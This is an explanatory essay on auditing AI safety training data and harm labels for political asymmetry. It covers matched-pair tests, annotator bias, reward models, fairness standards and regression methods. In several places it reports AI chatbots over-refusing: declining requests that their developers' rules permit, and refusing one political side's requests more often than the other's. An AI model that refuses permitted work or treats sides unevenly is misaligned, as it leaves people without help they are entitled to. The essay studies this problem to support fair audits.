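# Auditing safety training data for political asymmetry in what counts as harmful

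## How harm labels are made and where a political slant can enter

AI developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, and much of that training uses examples that people or other AI models have judged. These judgements, called harm labels, record whether an example is harmful, how harmful it is, or which of two responses is less harmful. An audit for political asymmetry checks whether comparable content receives the same label regardless of its politics.

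The sentences "Democrats are dishonest" and "Republicans are dishonest" are a matched pair, identical except for the target. If a labeller marks the first as hateful but not the second, the pair is discordant, and the harshness of the wording cannot explain the difference. Rozado (2023) ran such pairs through OpenAI's content filter for *Danger in the Machine*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates, which gave 6,764 sentences for each group. The filter's average hate score was higher for sentences about Democrats than for those about Republicans, and higher for sentences about women than for those about men.

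That filter dates from January 2023, and later results are mixed. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on hostile sentences that were identical except for which of 125 groups they named. OpenAI's newer filter gave an average score of 0.814 when the target was "Christians" and 0.417 when it was "woke people", on a scale from 0 to 1.

### From a written rule to a refusal

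Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), at Peking University and partner institutions, published the open safety data set *PKU-SafeRLHF* together with the steps that produced it, which makes it a convenient running example. Like most such projects, it begins with a written harm rule, which defines 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, with examples at each level.

Some of those examples are political. Under national security, "discussing private reactionary topics" is a minor harm and "undermining government credibility" is a moderate one. Under public order, an organised, unauthorised, medium-sized protest is a moderate harm. The list does not count inflating a government's credibility as a harm. This is rule asymmetry, unequal treatment written into the rule itself, so even a careful annotator would reproduce it by following the instructions.

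Wording can also matter when the rule is politically neutral. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the instructions given to AI models that label content cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate from 97% to 49% on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution. Gemma-2-9B's rate barely changed, from 34% to 35%. These results aren't about politics, but they show that two drafts of one policy can yield quite different labels. A clause that is vague mainly on topics one side raises could therefore concentrate errors on that side.

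The next step is to write the prompts, the requests used to train the model. Models wrote 77.6% of the prompts in the Peking University data set. The researchers chose 30 examples for each harm category, then gave the prompt-writing models those examples, the severity rules and a set of safety guidelines that each new prompt had to violate. The written rules therefore shaped which requests were in the data as well as how annotators judged them. If the starting examples of extremism all come from one political camp, the generated prompts will probably use that camp's vocabulary, and those words will appear mostly beside harmful labels, even if every label is correct.

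Gaps in coverage have the opposite effect. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models from several developers protect demographic groups unevenly. It suggests this is because safety data concentrate on well-publicized kinds of abuse and underrepresent others, such as language aimed at disabled people. The study tested only model behaviour, so it could not confirm this explanation, which is a good reason to examine the data directly.

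The next stage is labelling, for which Ji and colleagues combined AI labels with the work of 28 full-time annotators, apparently based in China. The texts were in English. Even competent, conscientious annotators in such a pool may read an American argument about policing differently from American readers. Application asymmetry, in which labellers apply a neutrally worded rule unevenly, arises at this stage. Rozado's party result fits this description, since a neutral rule that covers insults to Democrats also covers the same insults to Republicans.

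Annotators disagree a lot, so the way their votes are combined affects the final labels. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared one randomly drawn rater with the majority of the other raters on about 1.25 million comments from news sites. The single rater flagged roughly 60% of the comments that the majority called toxic, and 6.5% of the rest. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43.

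The rule for combining annotators' votes can widen or narrow the effect of a political imbalance among them. Suppose 60% of annotators lean left and 40% lean right, each flags only insults against their own side, and five annotators drawn at random vote on every item. Majority voting flags 68% of insults against the left and 32% of insults against the right, a wider gap than the 60/40 split in the pool. If one flag is enough to mark an item harmful, the figures become 99% and 92%, which nearly closes the gap but flags almost every insult. Real annotators' judgments overlap far more than this, but an auditor who has only the final labels cannot tell how much of a gap came from the annotators' views and how much from the voting rule.

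Models increasingly do the labelling. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two ways to build such a model. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the written policy, so it infers the rule from the labels and learns any slant in them as part of that rule. The newer kind takes the policy text as input and reasons about each case, which makes the policy easier to revise. This approach still depends on human judgement, since OpenAI trained its internal version by rewarding it for matching the decisions of human experts.

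The choice of model changes the outcome too. The gap Fasching and Lelkes found between "Christians" and "woke people" was about 0.40 in OpenAI's filter, 0.10 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.03 in Mistral's filter. Instructions can also tilt a model. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) assigned left-wing or right-wing personas to language models, and two of the larger models detected more of the hate speech aimed at their persona's own side. Few developers would assign a partisan persona on purpose, so this result is better evidence of how easily a labeller can tilt than of how it behaves by default.

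Many labels record which of two responses to the same prompt annotators judged better or less harmful. These records are called preference data. Ji and colleagues collected 166,800 comparisons, and in some of them annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately. Other projects gave less guidance. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues found in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) that crowdworkers on an influential Anthropic data set had no written definition of harm.

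Preference data train a reward model, a second model whose only job is to score responses. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, ties the scores to the annotators' choices:

P(response A beats response B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

R is the score, and training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Differences in the labels therefore become differences in reward. Suppose annotators comparing a refusal with a helpful answer prefer the refusal in 80 of 100 comparisons when the request is for a speech supporting stricter border control, but in only 50 of 100 when it is for a speech supporting looser control. A reward model that fits those choices exactly scores the refusal 1.39 points above the answer for the first request, since ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, and gives the two equal scores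 for the second.

The Peking University project also trained a cost model, which uses the yes-or-no harm labels directly. Training pushes a response's cost above zero if it is labeled harmful and below zero if it is labeled harmless, so a wrong label pushes the cost in the wrong direction.

In the last training stage, the chatbot produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards whatever scores well. The chatbot learns to refuse some requests, which means declining them in whole or in substance. If a user asks for a speech and gets a polite essay on why the topic is sensitive, that is also a refusal. Refusing a request that the developer's own rule permits is over-refusal. Some developers teach part of this without labels. OpenAI teaches its main reasoning models the text of its safety policies directly, a method it calls deliberative alignment,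 so a slant in the wording can reach the model with no annotator involved.

Separate filters check what goes into the finished chatbot and what comes out. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to flag content in sensitive areas and a slower reasoning model to examine what they flag. In some launches, this safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power. Filters can treat the parties differently even when the chatbot does not, and for reasons unrelated to harm labels. In March 2026, ChatGPT warned that links to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, might be unsafe, but gave no such warning for the Democratic platform ActBlue. OpenAI blamed a technical glitch, according to the incident summary in the OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026). An auditor who saw only the warning could have looked for its cause in the training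 data.

### Viewpoint asymmetry, political lean and demographic bias

Viewpoint asymmetry is a difference in harm labels or refusals between items that differ in political or ideological viewpoint but are alike in every respect the harm rule names. People often confuse it with political lean, which concerns the opinions a model expresses. Much of the public dispute is about lean, including the dispute behind the July 2025 executive order against "woke" AI in the US government, which Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) mentions. Rozado measured lean separately from the filter by giving ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, 14 of which placed its answers on the left. Those tests did not measure whether ChatGPT would refuse to write a conservative's speech.

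OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) also separates the two, scoring "political refusals" on one axis and "personal political expression" on another. It reports that OpenAI's models rarely refused political questions without good reason but more often presented opinions as their own. Other developers' models show a similar separation. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored Gemini 3.1 Pro at 91% and GPT-5.5 at 90% for even-handedness, but Gemini declined 8% of the requests and GPT-5.5 only 1%. These are overall refusal rates, so they don't show whether either model refused one side more than the other.

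A test for political slant can miss that a model refuses one side's requests more often than the other's. An AI judge, a language model that grades another model's responses, may find no slant in a refusal because it contains so little. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a judge built on Llama treated refusal as a possible harm in only about one case in fifteen.

Demographic bias is unequal treatment of groups defined by traits such as race, sex or disability. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) documents it in commercial moderation services, which flag too much of the speech about some groups and too little of the hatred aimed at others. This bias can occur without a political viewpoint. For example, allowing an insult to old people but flagging the same insult to young people is unfair, but hard to call left-wing or right-wing.

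The categories overlap on religion, immigration and gender. Many observers in the United States associate harsh criticism of Islam with the right and harsh criticism of evangelical Christianity with the left, whoever wrote it. Swapping one religion for the other therefore also changes the critic's probable politics. A rule against demeaning immigrants doesn't address how many a country should admit, but arguments for admitting fewer are more likely to mention immigrants near words such as "crime" or "burden". A labeller who reacts to the topic more than to the claim will flag those arguments more often.

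There is evidence that model labellers react to topic. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) added a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments, naming a topic and a speaker. Changing the topic words could systematically shift the models' toxicity judgements, even though the comments stayed the same.

An auditor can partly separate the effect of the group from the effect of the viewpoint by changing one at a time. Comparing an argument for admitting more immigrants with one for admitting fewer changes the viewpoint but not the group, while comparing the same insult aimed at two nationalities changes only the group. The effects are harder to separate for some pairs. "Christians" and "woke people" differ in politics, but one is a religious group and the other an ideological one, and many hate-speech rules protect religion but not political opinion.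 Across all seven systems, Fasching and Lelkes found average scores of 0.737 for hostile sentences about religious groups and 0.557 for those about ideological groups. Part of the gap between "Christians" and "woke people" may therefore come from a rule working as intended. Relabelling the data will not settle whether the rule should make that distinction.

### The order of an audit

The steps below build on one another, and skipping an early one usually spoils a later one.

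1. Set the standard. Write down which differences will count as unequal treatment before anyone sees a result, because afterwards it is too easy to choose the definition that gives the preferred answer.
2. Compare rates. Count how often the labels mark left-coded and right-coded items as harmful, and estimate the base rate, meaning how often each side's content in fact meets the harm rule. A raw gap may reflect nothing more than a sample in which one side broke the rule more often.
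3. Test matched pairs. With the wording held constant, the base rate drops out as an explanation.
4. Test the annotators. Have people of known and differing politics label the same items, and see whether the labels depend on who is in the pool.
5. Test the model labellers, using the same pairs and several wordings of the policy.
6. Trace the effect. Train small models on the data with and without the suspect labels and check whether their refusals change. Some uneven labels turn out to have little influence.
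7. Measure refusals in the finished model, with the outer filters switched off as well as on if the developer allows it.
8. Correct whatever the earlier steps identified. Rule asymmetry calls for a new rule, application asymmetry for new labels, and a faulty filter for neither.
9. Recheck with pairs that played no part in the correction, and confirm that the model still refuses what the rule forbids. A model that refuses nothing is perfectly symmetrical.

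## Deciding which differences count as unequal treatment

Suppose labellers marked 12% of the right-coded posts in a data set as harmful, but only 4% of the left-coded ones. Left-coded and right-coded describe content that most observers in a country associate with its political left or right, whoever wrote it. Some people would call this gap bias, and others would call it accurate labelling. They may agree on every fact about the data and still disagree about the gap because they have different standards of equal treatment.

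### Three standards and one case

The narrowest standard requires labellers to apply a rule the same way to similar cases. It flags two posts that break the rule in the same way but receive different labels. It can't detect slant in the rule itself, so labellers who faithfully applied the Peking University rule on government credibility would pass.

The stricter standard of equal rates requires labellers to mark the same share of left-coded and right-coded items as harmful. An auditor can calculate these shares in minutes, and comparing them can reveal a slanted rule as well as slanted labelling.

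Another standard is whether people across the political spectrum could accept the rule itself, regardless of the labels it produces, including people whose side it will catch more often. An auditor can measure this by showing the rule to a politically balanced panel and requiring a majority of both its left-leaning and its right-leaning members to accept it. This test flags asymmetry in the rule, but it doesn't show how labellers apply the rule.

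According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the political philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, argued that no institution could satisfy all three, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. Applying a rule consistently is close to neutrality of procedure, and equal rates are close to neutrality of effect. Neutrality of aim concerns what the rule's author intended. An auditor can rarely observe that, but can ask a balanced panel about the rule as a practical substitute.

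The standards give different results for vaccine misinformation. According to Tech Policy Press' *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*, social media platforms' policies on COVID-19 did not explicitly target political content. But this misinformation was more common in vaccine-sceptical communities, which increasingly described refusing vaccines as a civil right, a message aligned with political conservatism. Those communities therefore faced most of the enforcement. The researchers relied on the platforms' stated policies, so they could not tell whether the platforms had also applied them unevenly.

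Some invented numbers make the conflict exact. A rule says to mark any false claim that could lead someone to refuse a vaccine. The data contain 1,000 left-coded and 1,000 right-coded posts about health, of which 40 and 120 break the rule. Here are three ways of labelling them:

| What the labellers do | Left-coded posts marked | Right-coded posts marked | Same rule applied alike? | Equal rates? |
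|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark every violation and nothing else | 4% | 12% | Yes | No |
| Mark only 40 violations on each side | 4% | 4% | No | Yes |
| Mark every violation, plus 80 harmless left-coded posts | 12% | 12% | No | Yes |

When the two sides break a rule at different rates, even perfect labelling fails the equal-rates standard. Labellers could meet it only by overlooking violations on one side or inventing them on the other.

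All three rows use the same rule, so the panel's verdict is the same for each. Suppose 80% of the panel's left-leaning members accept the rule but only 48% of its right-leaning members do. The rule fails, even where labellers applied it perfectly. The developer then narrows it to false claims that a vaccine kills or sterilises people, and support rises to 85% on the left and 62% on the right. The rule now passes, but the rates at which posts break it can still be unequal. If 15 of 1,000 left-coded posts and 40 of 1,000 right-coded posts break the narrower rule, the rates are 1.5% and 4%.

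For an audit of labels, even application is the best main test, because it is the only one of the three that perfect labelling always passes. Unequal rates are a good reason to look further. The panel covers what the main test misses, but majorities on both sides may accept a rule that is unfair to a small group that belongs to neither.

### When a difference is justified

The slogans "Punch a fascist" and "Deport illegal immigrants" come from opposite sides of US politics. A rule against calls for violence covers the first, which urges an assault, but not the second, which urges a government policy. The same rule would cover the right-coded slogan "Hang the traitors" but not the left-coded "Tax the rich". The slogans in each pair should be labeled differently because only one of them calls for violence.

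The public also treats severity as relevant. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) showed invented social media posts to 2,622 people in Germany and the United States. The posts varied in topic, severity, sender and target. Respondents were 55 percentage points more likely to support platform action against extremely violent posts than against moderately discriminatory ones. The identity of the individual sender or target made almost no difference.

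Falsehood can also justify a difference if the rule covers false claims. "The 2020 US election was stolen from Donald Trump" is false and "Joe Biden won the 2020 US election" is true, so a rule against election misinformation should treat them differently. One side may sometimes post more falsehoods. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) studied Community Notes, a programme on the social network X in which a note needs agreement from users who usually disagree. These users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on the platform. Bias among professional fact-checkers cannot explain that result, because they did not make the decisions. However, the study grouped posts by their authors' politics, so an auditor can't use it to determine how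 often right-coded content in a particular data set is false.

The choice of which falsehoods to cover can still be slanted. A rule that covers false claims about election fraud and climate change but not about genetically modified food may be accurate on every item and still restrict mostly one side's claims. Before accepting falsehood as the reason for a difference in treatment, an auditor should therefore check the list of topics as well as the facts.

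### Rules that protect some groups more than others

Whether two items are comparable depends on the harm rule. Under a rule against racial insults, "White people are stupid" and "Black people are stupid" are a matched pair, and labellers who mark only one have applied the rule unevenly. Under a rule against insults to racial minorities, they are not comparable, at least in the United States, and marking only the second is correct. An auditor who checks only for even application would approve those labels, and anyone who thinks them unfair is objecting to the rule rather than to how labellers applied it.

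The best argument for the unequal rule is that if harm labels exist to prevent harm, they should reflect how much harm the words do. The same insult may do more harm to people who already face exclusion or violence. It may also drive them out of public debate, a long-standing concern among democratic theorists. On this view, a rule that ignores social position treats different cases as if they were the same. Some countries give racial or religious minorities specific legal protection on similar grounds.

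The best argument against considering a target's vulnerability is that labellers must then decide who is vulnerable, which the two sides disagree about. *Ideological (A-)Symmetries in Moral Judgments of Online Hate*, which reports experiments with 903 people in Germany and 490 in the United States, found that liberals and conservatives differed in their sensitivity to hateful comments depending on the target. Both based their judgements partly on how vulnerable they thought the victim was. If labellers judge vulnerability for themselves, their politics will therefore affect the data. A fixed list of protected groups avoids this problem, but a list written for one country can be wrong for another. Christians are a majority in the United States and a persecuted minority in some other countries, and the same chatbot may be used in both.

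Democrats and Republicans largely agree about which hateful posts should be removed from social media. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, asked 3,357 Americans to imagine running a platform and decide what to do with such posts. Respondents removed 60.4% of posts aimed at Black people, 58.6% of those aimed at Jews, 54.8% of those aimed at Palestinians and 54.6% of those aimed at white people. Members of both parties prioritized removing posts against Black people and Jews over posts against white people. The main exception was that only Democrats did the same for posts against Palestinians.

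These results fit a rule that protects every group but treats attacks on some as more serious. They offer little support for a rule that leaves majorities unprotected. But the results may not hold for politically divisive groups. Munzert and colleagues found that left-leaning respondents saw more hatred than right-leaning ones did in posts against women, Muslim immigrants and the political left, but not in posts against the political right.

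### What partisans disagree about

Most of the evidence on how often a harm rule could win majorities on both political sides comes from surveys that ask whether social media posts should be removed. These surveys are an imperfect guide to harm labels, because someone can think a post is harmful and still want it left up. But a developer who trains a chatbot to refuse whatever annotators call harmful treats the two judgments as one.

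Disagreement about facts explains only part of the partisan gap. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, surveyed 1,120 US Democrats and Republicans. Each saw two headlines, one favourable to each party, and learned that fact-checkers had found both false. The probability of wanting a headline removed was 69% for Democrats and 34% for Republicans. The probability of reporting it as harmful, which is closer to what a harm label records, was 49% for Democrats and 27% for Republicans. Republicans were also more likely to call removal censorship (65%, compared with 29% of Democrats).

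Some respondents didn't believe the fact-checkers and rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate. The partisan gap was about as large among people who agreed that the headlines were false, so most of it seems to reflect different views about removal itself. Democrats also showed some favouritism, wanting to remove 75% of the false headlines that favoured Republicans but 64% of those that favoured their own party, while Republicans treated the two kinds alike. Drawing annotators mostly from one party could therefore change both the number of harm labels and their balance between the parties.

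People's support for removing misinformation depends on its topic. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) collected 40,845 judgements from 2,564 Americans about posts denying the Holocaust, the 2020 election result, the safety of vaccines or climate change. Respondents chose removal in 71% of the Holocaust cases and 58% of the climate cases. Most Democrats favoured removal on all four topics. Republicans clearly favoured it only for Holocaust denial, were almost evenly split on elections and vaccines, and mostly preferred to do nothing about climate change denial.

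Kozyreva and colleagues acknowledge that on three of their four topics, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to dispute the facts. For example, 84% of Democrats but 32% of Republicans rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. Democrats and Republicans with accurate beliefs still differed on whether to remove posts, but the size of the gap might change with falsehoods popular on the left. Respondents of both parties were more willing to remove posts with severe consequences. Across the whole sample, respondents were 9 percentage points more likely to remove a post with severe consequences than one with none. That is some reason to expect a rule limited to serious harm to win wider support, as in the invented vaccine case.

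On hate speech, the parties disagree more about how much to remove than about what is worst. In the study by Solomon and colleagues, Democrats were roughly 10 to 20 points more likely than Republicans to remove or restrict most kinds of post. The largest gap, 24.9 points, was over removing dehumanising posts, but both parties responded to severity in the same direction. They also misjudged each other. Democrats, for example, underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts against Black people, Jews and Palestinians. An auditor should therefore ask people on each side directly instead of relying on one side's guesses about the other.

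The pattern also appears in some countries outside the United States, but not in all. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that called its target a "filthy animal" who should be punished. 72% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account, ranging from 56% in the United States to 82% in France. People near the left end of the political scale were more supportive than people near the right end by 14 points in France and 24 points in the United Kingdom, but there was no detectable difference in Slovakia or South Africa. People's views on free speech predicted their support more consistently, with gaps of 11 to 30 points in all ten countries.

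Changing whether the attack concerned ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation had only small effects in the pooled results. But the post described the target only as different from the attacker, so respondents never had to choose between protecting a minority and protecting a majority, and the result does not settle the argument about protected groups.

People may also judge chatbots differently from social media. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany to rate how important different features were in choosing an AI service, on a scale from 1 to 7. Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content scored 5.65 in the United States and 5.29 in Germany, while encouraging positive social values scored 4.55 and 4.43. People on the left gave more weight to safety and to reducing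 bias than people on the right did. Stronger support for free speech was associated with slightly more support for safety measures, the opposite of the usual result for social media. However, the questions were abstract, and people who want protection from "harmful content" may have different content in mind.

### Whether a left lean is inevitable

If safe models must lean left, an auditor might be tempted to accept uneven labels as the price of safety. The best-known case for such a lean is Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. "Alignment" here means training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, three goals that many developers share. The argument has four main premises:

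1. Training a model to be harmless and honest means giving it values. These goals are not politically neutral technical requirements.
2. In practice, harmlessness means preventing things like hate speech, exclusion and misinformation. These aims draw on care, fairness and inclusion, which liberals emphasise.
3. Many conservatives also want weight given to loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines leave out.
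4. Honesty means following the best evidence, and people who reject that evidence on climate change or vaccines are more often on the far right.

Hagendorff concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment. Helpfulness plays little part in the argument and, if anything, counts against it, since a helpful model would write a good speech for either side.

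The first premise is sound. The second is true of many current guidelines, but it doesn't follow from the meaning of "harm". *Moving Morality Beyond the In-Group* summarises the standard finding that conservatives value loyalty, authority and purity as well as avoiding harm and being fair. Research reviewed in *Moral foundations theory, political identity, and the depiction of morality* found that perceived harm was the best predictor of moral condemnation for both liberals and conservatives. If both sides care about harm, the lean must come largely from the examples developers choose. A harm rule could also list mockery of religion, encouragement of drug use or contempt for soldiers, and a model trained on it would probably lean differently.

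The third premise also describes a choice. Hagendorff calls it a design choice, and some developers have made a different one. The Peking University rule, for example, counts undermining a government's credibility as a harm, which gives weight to authority. Hagendorff also supports the case for left-wing values with evidence that left-led governments tend to spend less on the military, reduce inequality and improve public health. But the left already emphasises these outcomes, so the argument is partly circular. Someone who judged governments by economic growth or border security might reach a different conclusion.

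The fourth premise is the strongest. A model that answers accurately will contradict one side more often on any topic where that side is more often wrong, and changing its answers to look balanced would make them misleading. But how far its answers lean overall depends on which topics people ask about, and facts leave many political questions open. For example, a model can state that humans are warming the planet and then write an honest case for or against a carbon tax.

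The claim that the lean is "inevitable" also has empirical problems. Hagendorff attributes the lean mainly to the later stages of training, when developers teach a model how to behave. But *The Neutral Mask* (2026) found that this training left the partisan structure inside one language model intact, which suggests some of it was there beforehand. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found the strongest left-libertarian lean when prompts were in English, and more centrist or right-leaning answers in languages such as Turkish and Romanian, depending on the model. If harmlessness and honesty required a particular lean, it should not change so much with the language. Hagendorff could reply that safety training works less well outside English, and these results don't rule that out.

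A political lean also seems fairly easy to reduce. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes research in which users saw a left-wing slant in popular chatbots. After a small change to the instructions, many of the models gave answers that users found more neutral and trusted more. This would be a strong reply to Hagendorff if the adjusted models remained just as harmless and honest, but perceived slant and trust don't measure harmlessness or honesty.

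Hagendorff concedes that many studies of political lean use poor methods, especially those that give chatbots questionnaires written for people, but argues that so many similar findings must reflect something real. That is plausible, though many similar findings are less persuasive if the studies share the same flaw.

The nearest published alternative is *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025), which appeared four months before Hagendorff's article and is cited in it. Fisher and colleagues agree that complete neutrality is impossible, because a moderate answer is itself a political position and saying nothing may help whichever side is already stronger. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it, including presenting every reasonable view, labeling the model's own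 bias and declining to answer.

Each method has a drawback. Refusing every political question would be even-handed but unhelpful, and Fisher and colleagues warn that refusing only one side's questions makes the system as a whole biased. The method closest to an audit is what they call uniform neutrality, written M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), which means that the model M should give roughly the same response to a request x whether it comes with background information K or L. A matched pair applies the same idea but varies the content itself instead of the background information.

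Hagendorff accepts that developers might approximate neutrality but objects that genuine neutrality would mean indifference to harm. That is a reasonable objection to a model that treats every opinion as equally good, but not to applying a harm rule evenly. Even if every premise were true, the argument would give labellers no reason to mark "Democrats are dishonest" as hateful and leave "Republicans are dishonest" unmarked.

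### A standard to fix in advance

An auditor could adopt the following text before seeing any labels. Its five-point threshold is a judgement call, and a developer with more data or higher stakes might choose a smaller one. In 1,000 matched pairs, labellers would reach the threshold if they marked only the right-coded item as harmful in 80 pairs and only the left-coded item in 30, since (80 − 30) / 1,000 = 5%.

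1. **Main test.** Labels are unequal if items that match in every respect the harm rule names, but differ in viewpoint, receive harm labels at rates that differ by at least five percentage points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The test is the same whichever side the gap disadvantages.
2. **Justified differences.** A difference in labels is justified if the items differ in severity, in truth or in another respect that the rule names. Two reviewers with opposing politics must agree on this without seeing the labels. If they disagree, the auditor reports the item separately.
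3. **Overall rates.** A gap in the overall share of left-coded and right-coded items marked harmful is a reason to investigate. It is not a finding of unequal treatment.
4. **The rule.** A panel with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning people, drawn from the countries where the developer offers the model, reviews each clause and the list of topics it covers. The auditor reports any clause that lacks majority support on either side as contested, even if labellers applied it perfectly. If a law or contract defines neutrality, the auditor reports the result under that definition as well.
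5. **Protected groups.** If the rule protects some groups more than others, the auditor reports the results twice, once under the rule as written and once as if it protected every group equally.
6. **Changes.** The auditor dates and explains any change to this standard, and reports the results under the original version too.

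## Comparing how often each side is labelled or removed

An audit can begin by counting the existing labels, which requires no new annotators. But if a larger share of one side's items is labelled harmful, the labellers may have treated similar items differently, or that side's items may have broken the rule more often. This is the base-rate problem, and it undermines many public claims about political bias in moderation.

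### Drawing and coding a sample

The auditor should sample from the whole data set, including items labelled harmless. Drawing equal numbers of harmful and harmless items gives the auditor plenty of both, but distorts the rates unless the auditor weights the items back to their original proportions.

If political items are a small part of the data, the auditor will have to search for them. Topic words such as "abortion" or "policing" are safer search terms than slogans or slurs. If the search list contains cruder language from one side, the search will collect that side's worst items and create a gap in label or removal rates, even if both sides were judged by the same standard.

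The sample also has to be large enough. If labellers mark 5% of one side's mild items and 10% of the other's, the difference just reaches the five-point threshold set in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 430 mild items from each side.

Coders then record each item's topic and viewpoint without seeing its harm label. Someone who knows that labellers marked a post as harmful may read it as more extreme than it is and be quicker to assign it to the side they dislike. The coders should include people from both sides of politics, and they need separate options for items that belong to neither side and items that are unclear. For a request to a chatbot, they code the viewpoint of the text the user asked for. If a post quotes an insult to condemn it, they code the viewpoint of the condemnation.

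Different coders grade severity by reading the harm rule and judging how seriously each item breaks it, again without seeing the label. Replacing the names of parties and politicians with neutral placeholders helps a little, although coders will often guess the side anyway. Severity grades that came with the data, such as those in the Peking University data set, are harm labels too, so an auditor who used them to save work would be checking suspect labels against each other.

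Language models can do much of this coding if people check the results. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) had three models vote on each video's topic and stance. They tested the selection of relevant videos against 300 that they had labelled by hand, including 100 chosen because the models had disagreed about them.

### Two gaps that look alike

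Suppose the coded sample contains 1,000 left-coded and 1,000 right-coded items. Here are the labels for the left-coded items, with two possibilities for the right-coded ones:

| | Severe items marked harmful | Mild items marked harmful | All items marked harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-coded | 160 of 200 (80%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Right-coded, case A | 240 of 300 (80%) | 35 of 700 (5%) | 275 of 1,000 (27.5%) |
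| Right-coded, case B | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |

The overall gaps in the last column are similar, at 7.5 points in case A and 8 points in case B, but only case B shows uneven labelling. In case A, labellers marked severe items at the same rate on both sides, and did the same for mild items. The gap exists only because more of the right-coded items were severe. In case B, both sides have the same number of severe items, but labellers marked mild items three times as often when they were right-coded.

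An auditor can summarize this in one number by recalculating the right-coded rate as if the right-coded items had the same mix of severity as the left-coded ones. In case A, the adjusted rate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%, and the gap disappears. In case B, it is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15% = 28%, and the whole gap remains.

A significance test on the overall gap would not have distinguished the cases. With samples of this size, the 95% margin of error on case A's gap is about 3.7 points, so its 7.5-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. That gap reflects a real difference in what people wrote. In case B, the gap among mild items is 10 points, with a margin of about 2.9, so it is clearly above the five-point threshold.

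Labelling can also be uneven when the overall rates are equal. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 right-coded items were severe, and labellers marked 80 of those and 120 of the 900 mild ones. The overall rate would be 20%, the same as for the left-coded items, but labellers would have marked 13.3% of the mild right-coded items and only 5% of the mild left-coded ones. An auditor should therefore compare rates within severity levels even when there is no overall gap.

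Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, state the two comparisons formally. They call equal overall rates "independence":

P(marked | left) = P(marked | right)

They call equal rates among items that are alike in every justifiable respect "separation". Here J stands for those respects, such as whether an item contains hate speech:

P(marked | left, J) = P(marked | right, J)

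Case A fails independence but satisfies separation, while case B fails both. Most of the argument is about what belongs in J, which under the standard adopted earlier should contain only what the harm rule names. An auditor can test separation only where both sides have comparable items. If every severe item about abortion is left-coded, there are no severe right-coded items on that topic to compare them with.

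Two levels of severity may also be too few. Suppose the "mild" level mixes harmless items, which labellers never mark, with borderline ones, which they mark a quarter of the time regardless of side. If the mild items include 160 borderline left-coded ones and 480 borderline right-coded ones, labellers will mark 40 and 120 of them. These are the same numbers as in case B, even though the labellers treated both sides equally. Before reporting a gap within a level, the auditor should split that level further and check whether the gap remains.

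### The regression form

With many topics and several levels of severity, a table soon has too many cells with too few items in each. A regression handles them together. The usual choice is a logistic regression, which models the odds of a harm label, meaning the probability of getting one divided by the probability of not getting one:

ln(odds of a harm label) = a + b·Right + c·Severe + d·(Right × Severe)

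"Right" is 1 for right-coded items and 0 for left-coded ones, and "Severe" is 1 for severe items and 0 for mild ones. The coefficient b measures the difference between the sides among mild items, and b + d measures it among severe items. In case A, b and d are both zero. In case B, b is about 1.21, so the odds of a harm label are e^1.21 ≈ 3.35 times as high for a mild right-coded item as for a mild left-coded one. In that case d is −1.21, so the two sides do not differ among severe items.

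Leaving out the last term would be a mistake in case B. The model would then give a single odds ratio of about 2.2 for all items, which is too low for the mild ones and too high for the severe ones. Differences may be concentrated in the mild items, because labellers have the most discretion there.

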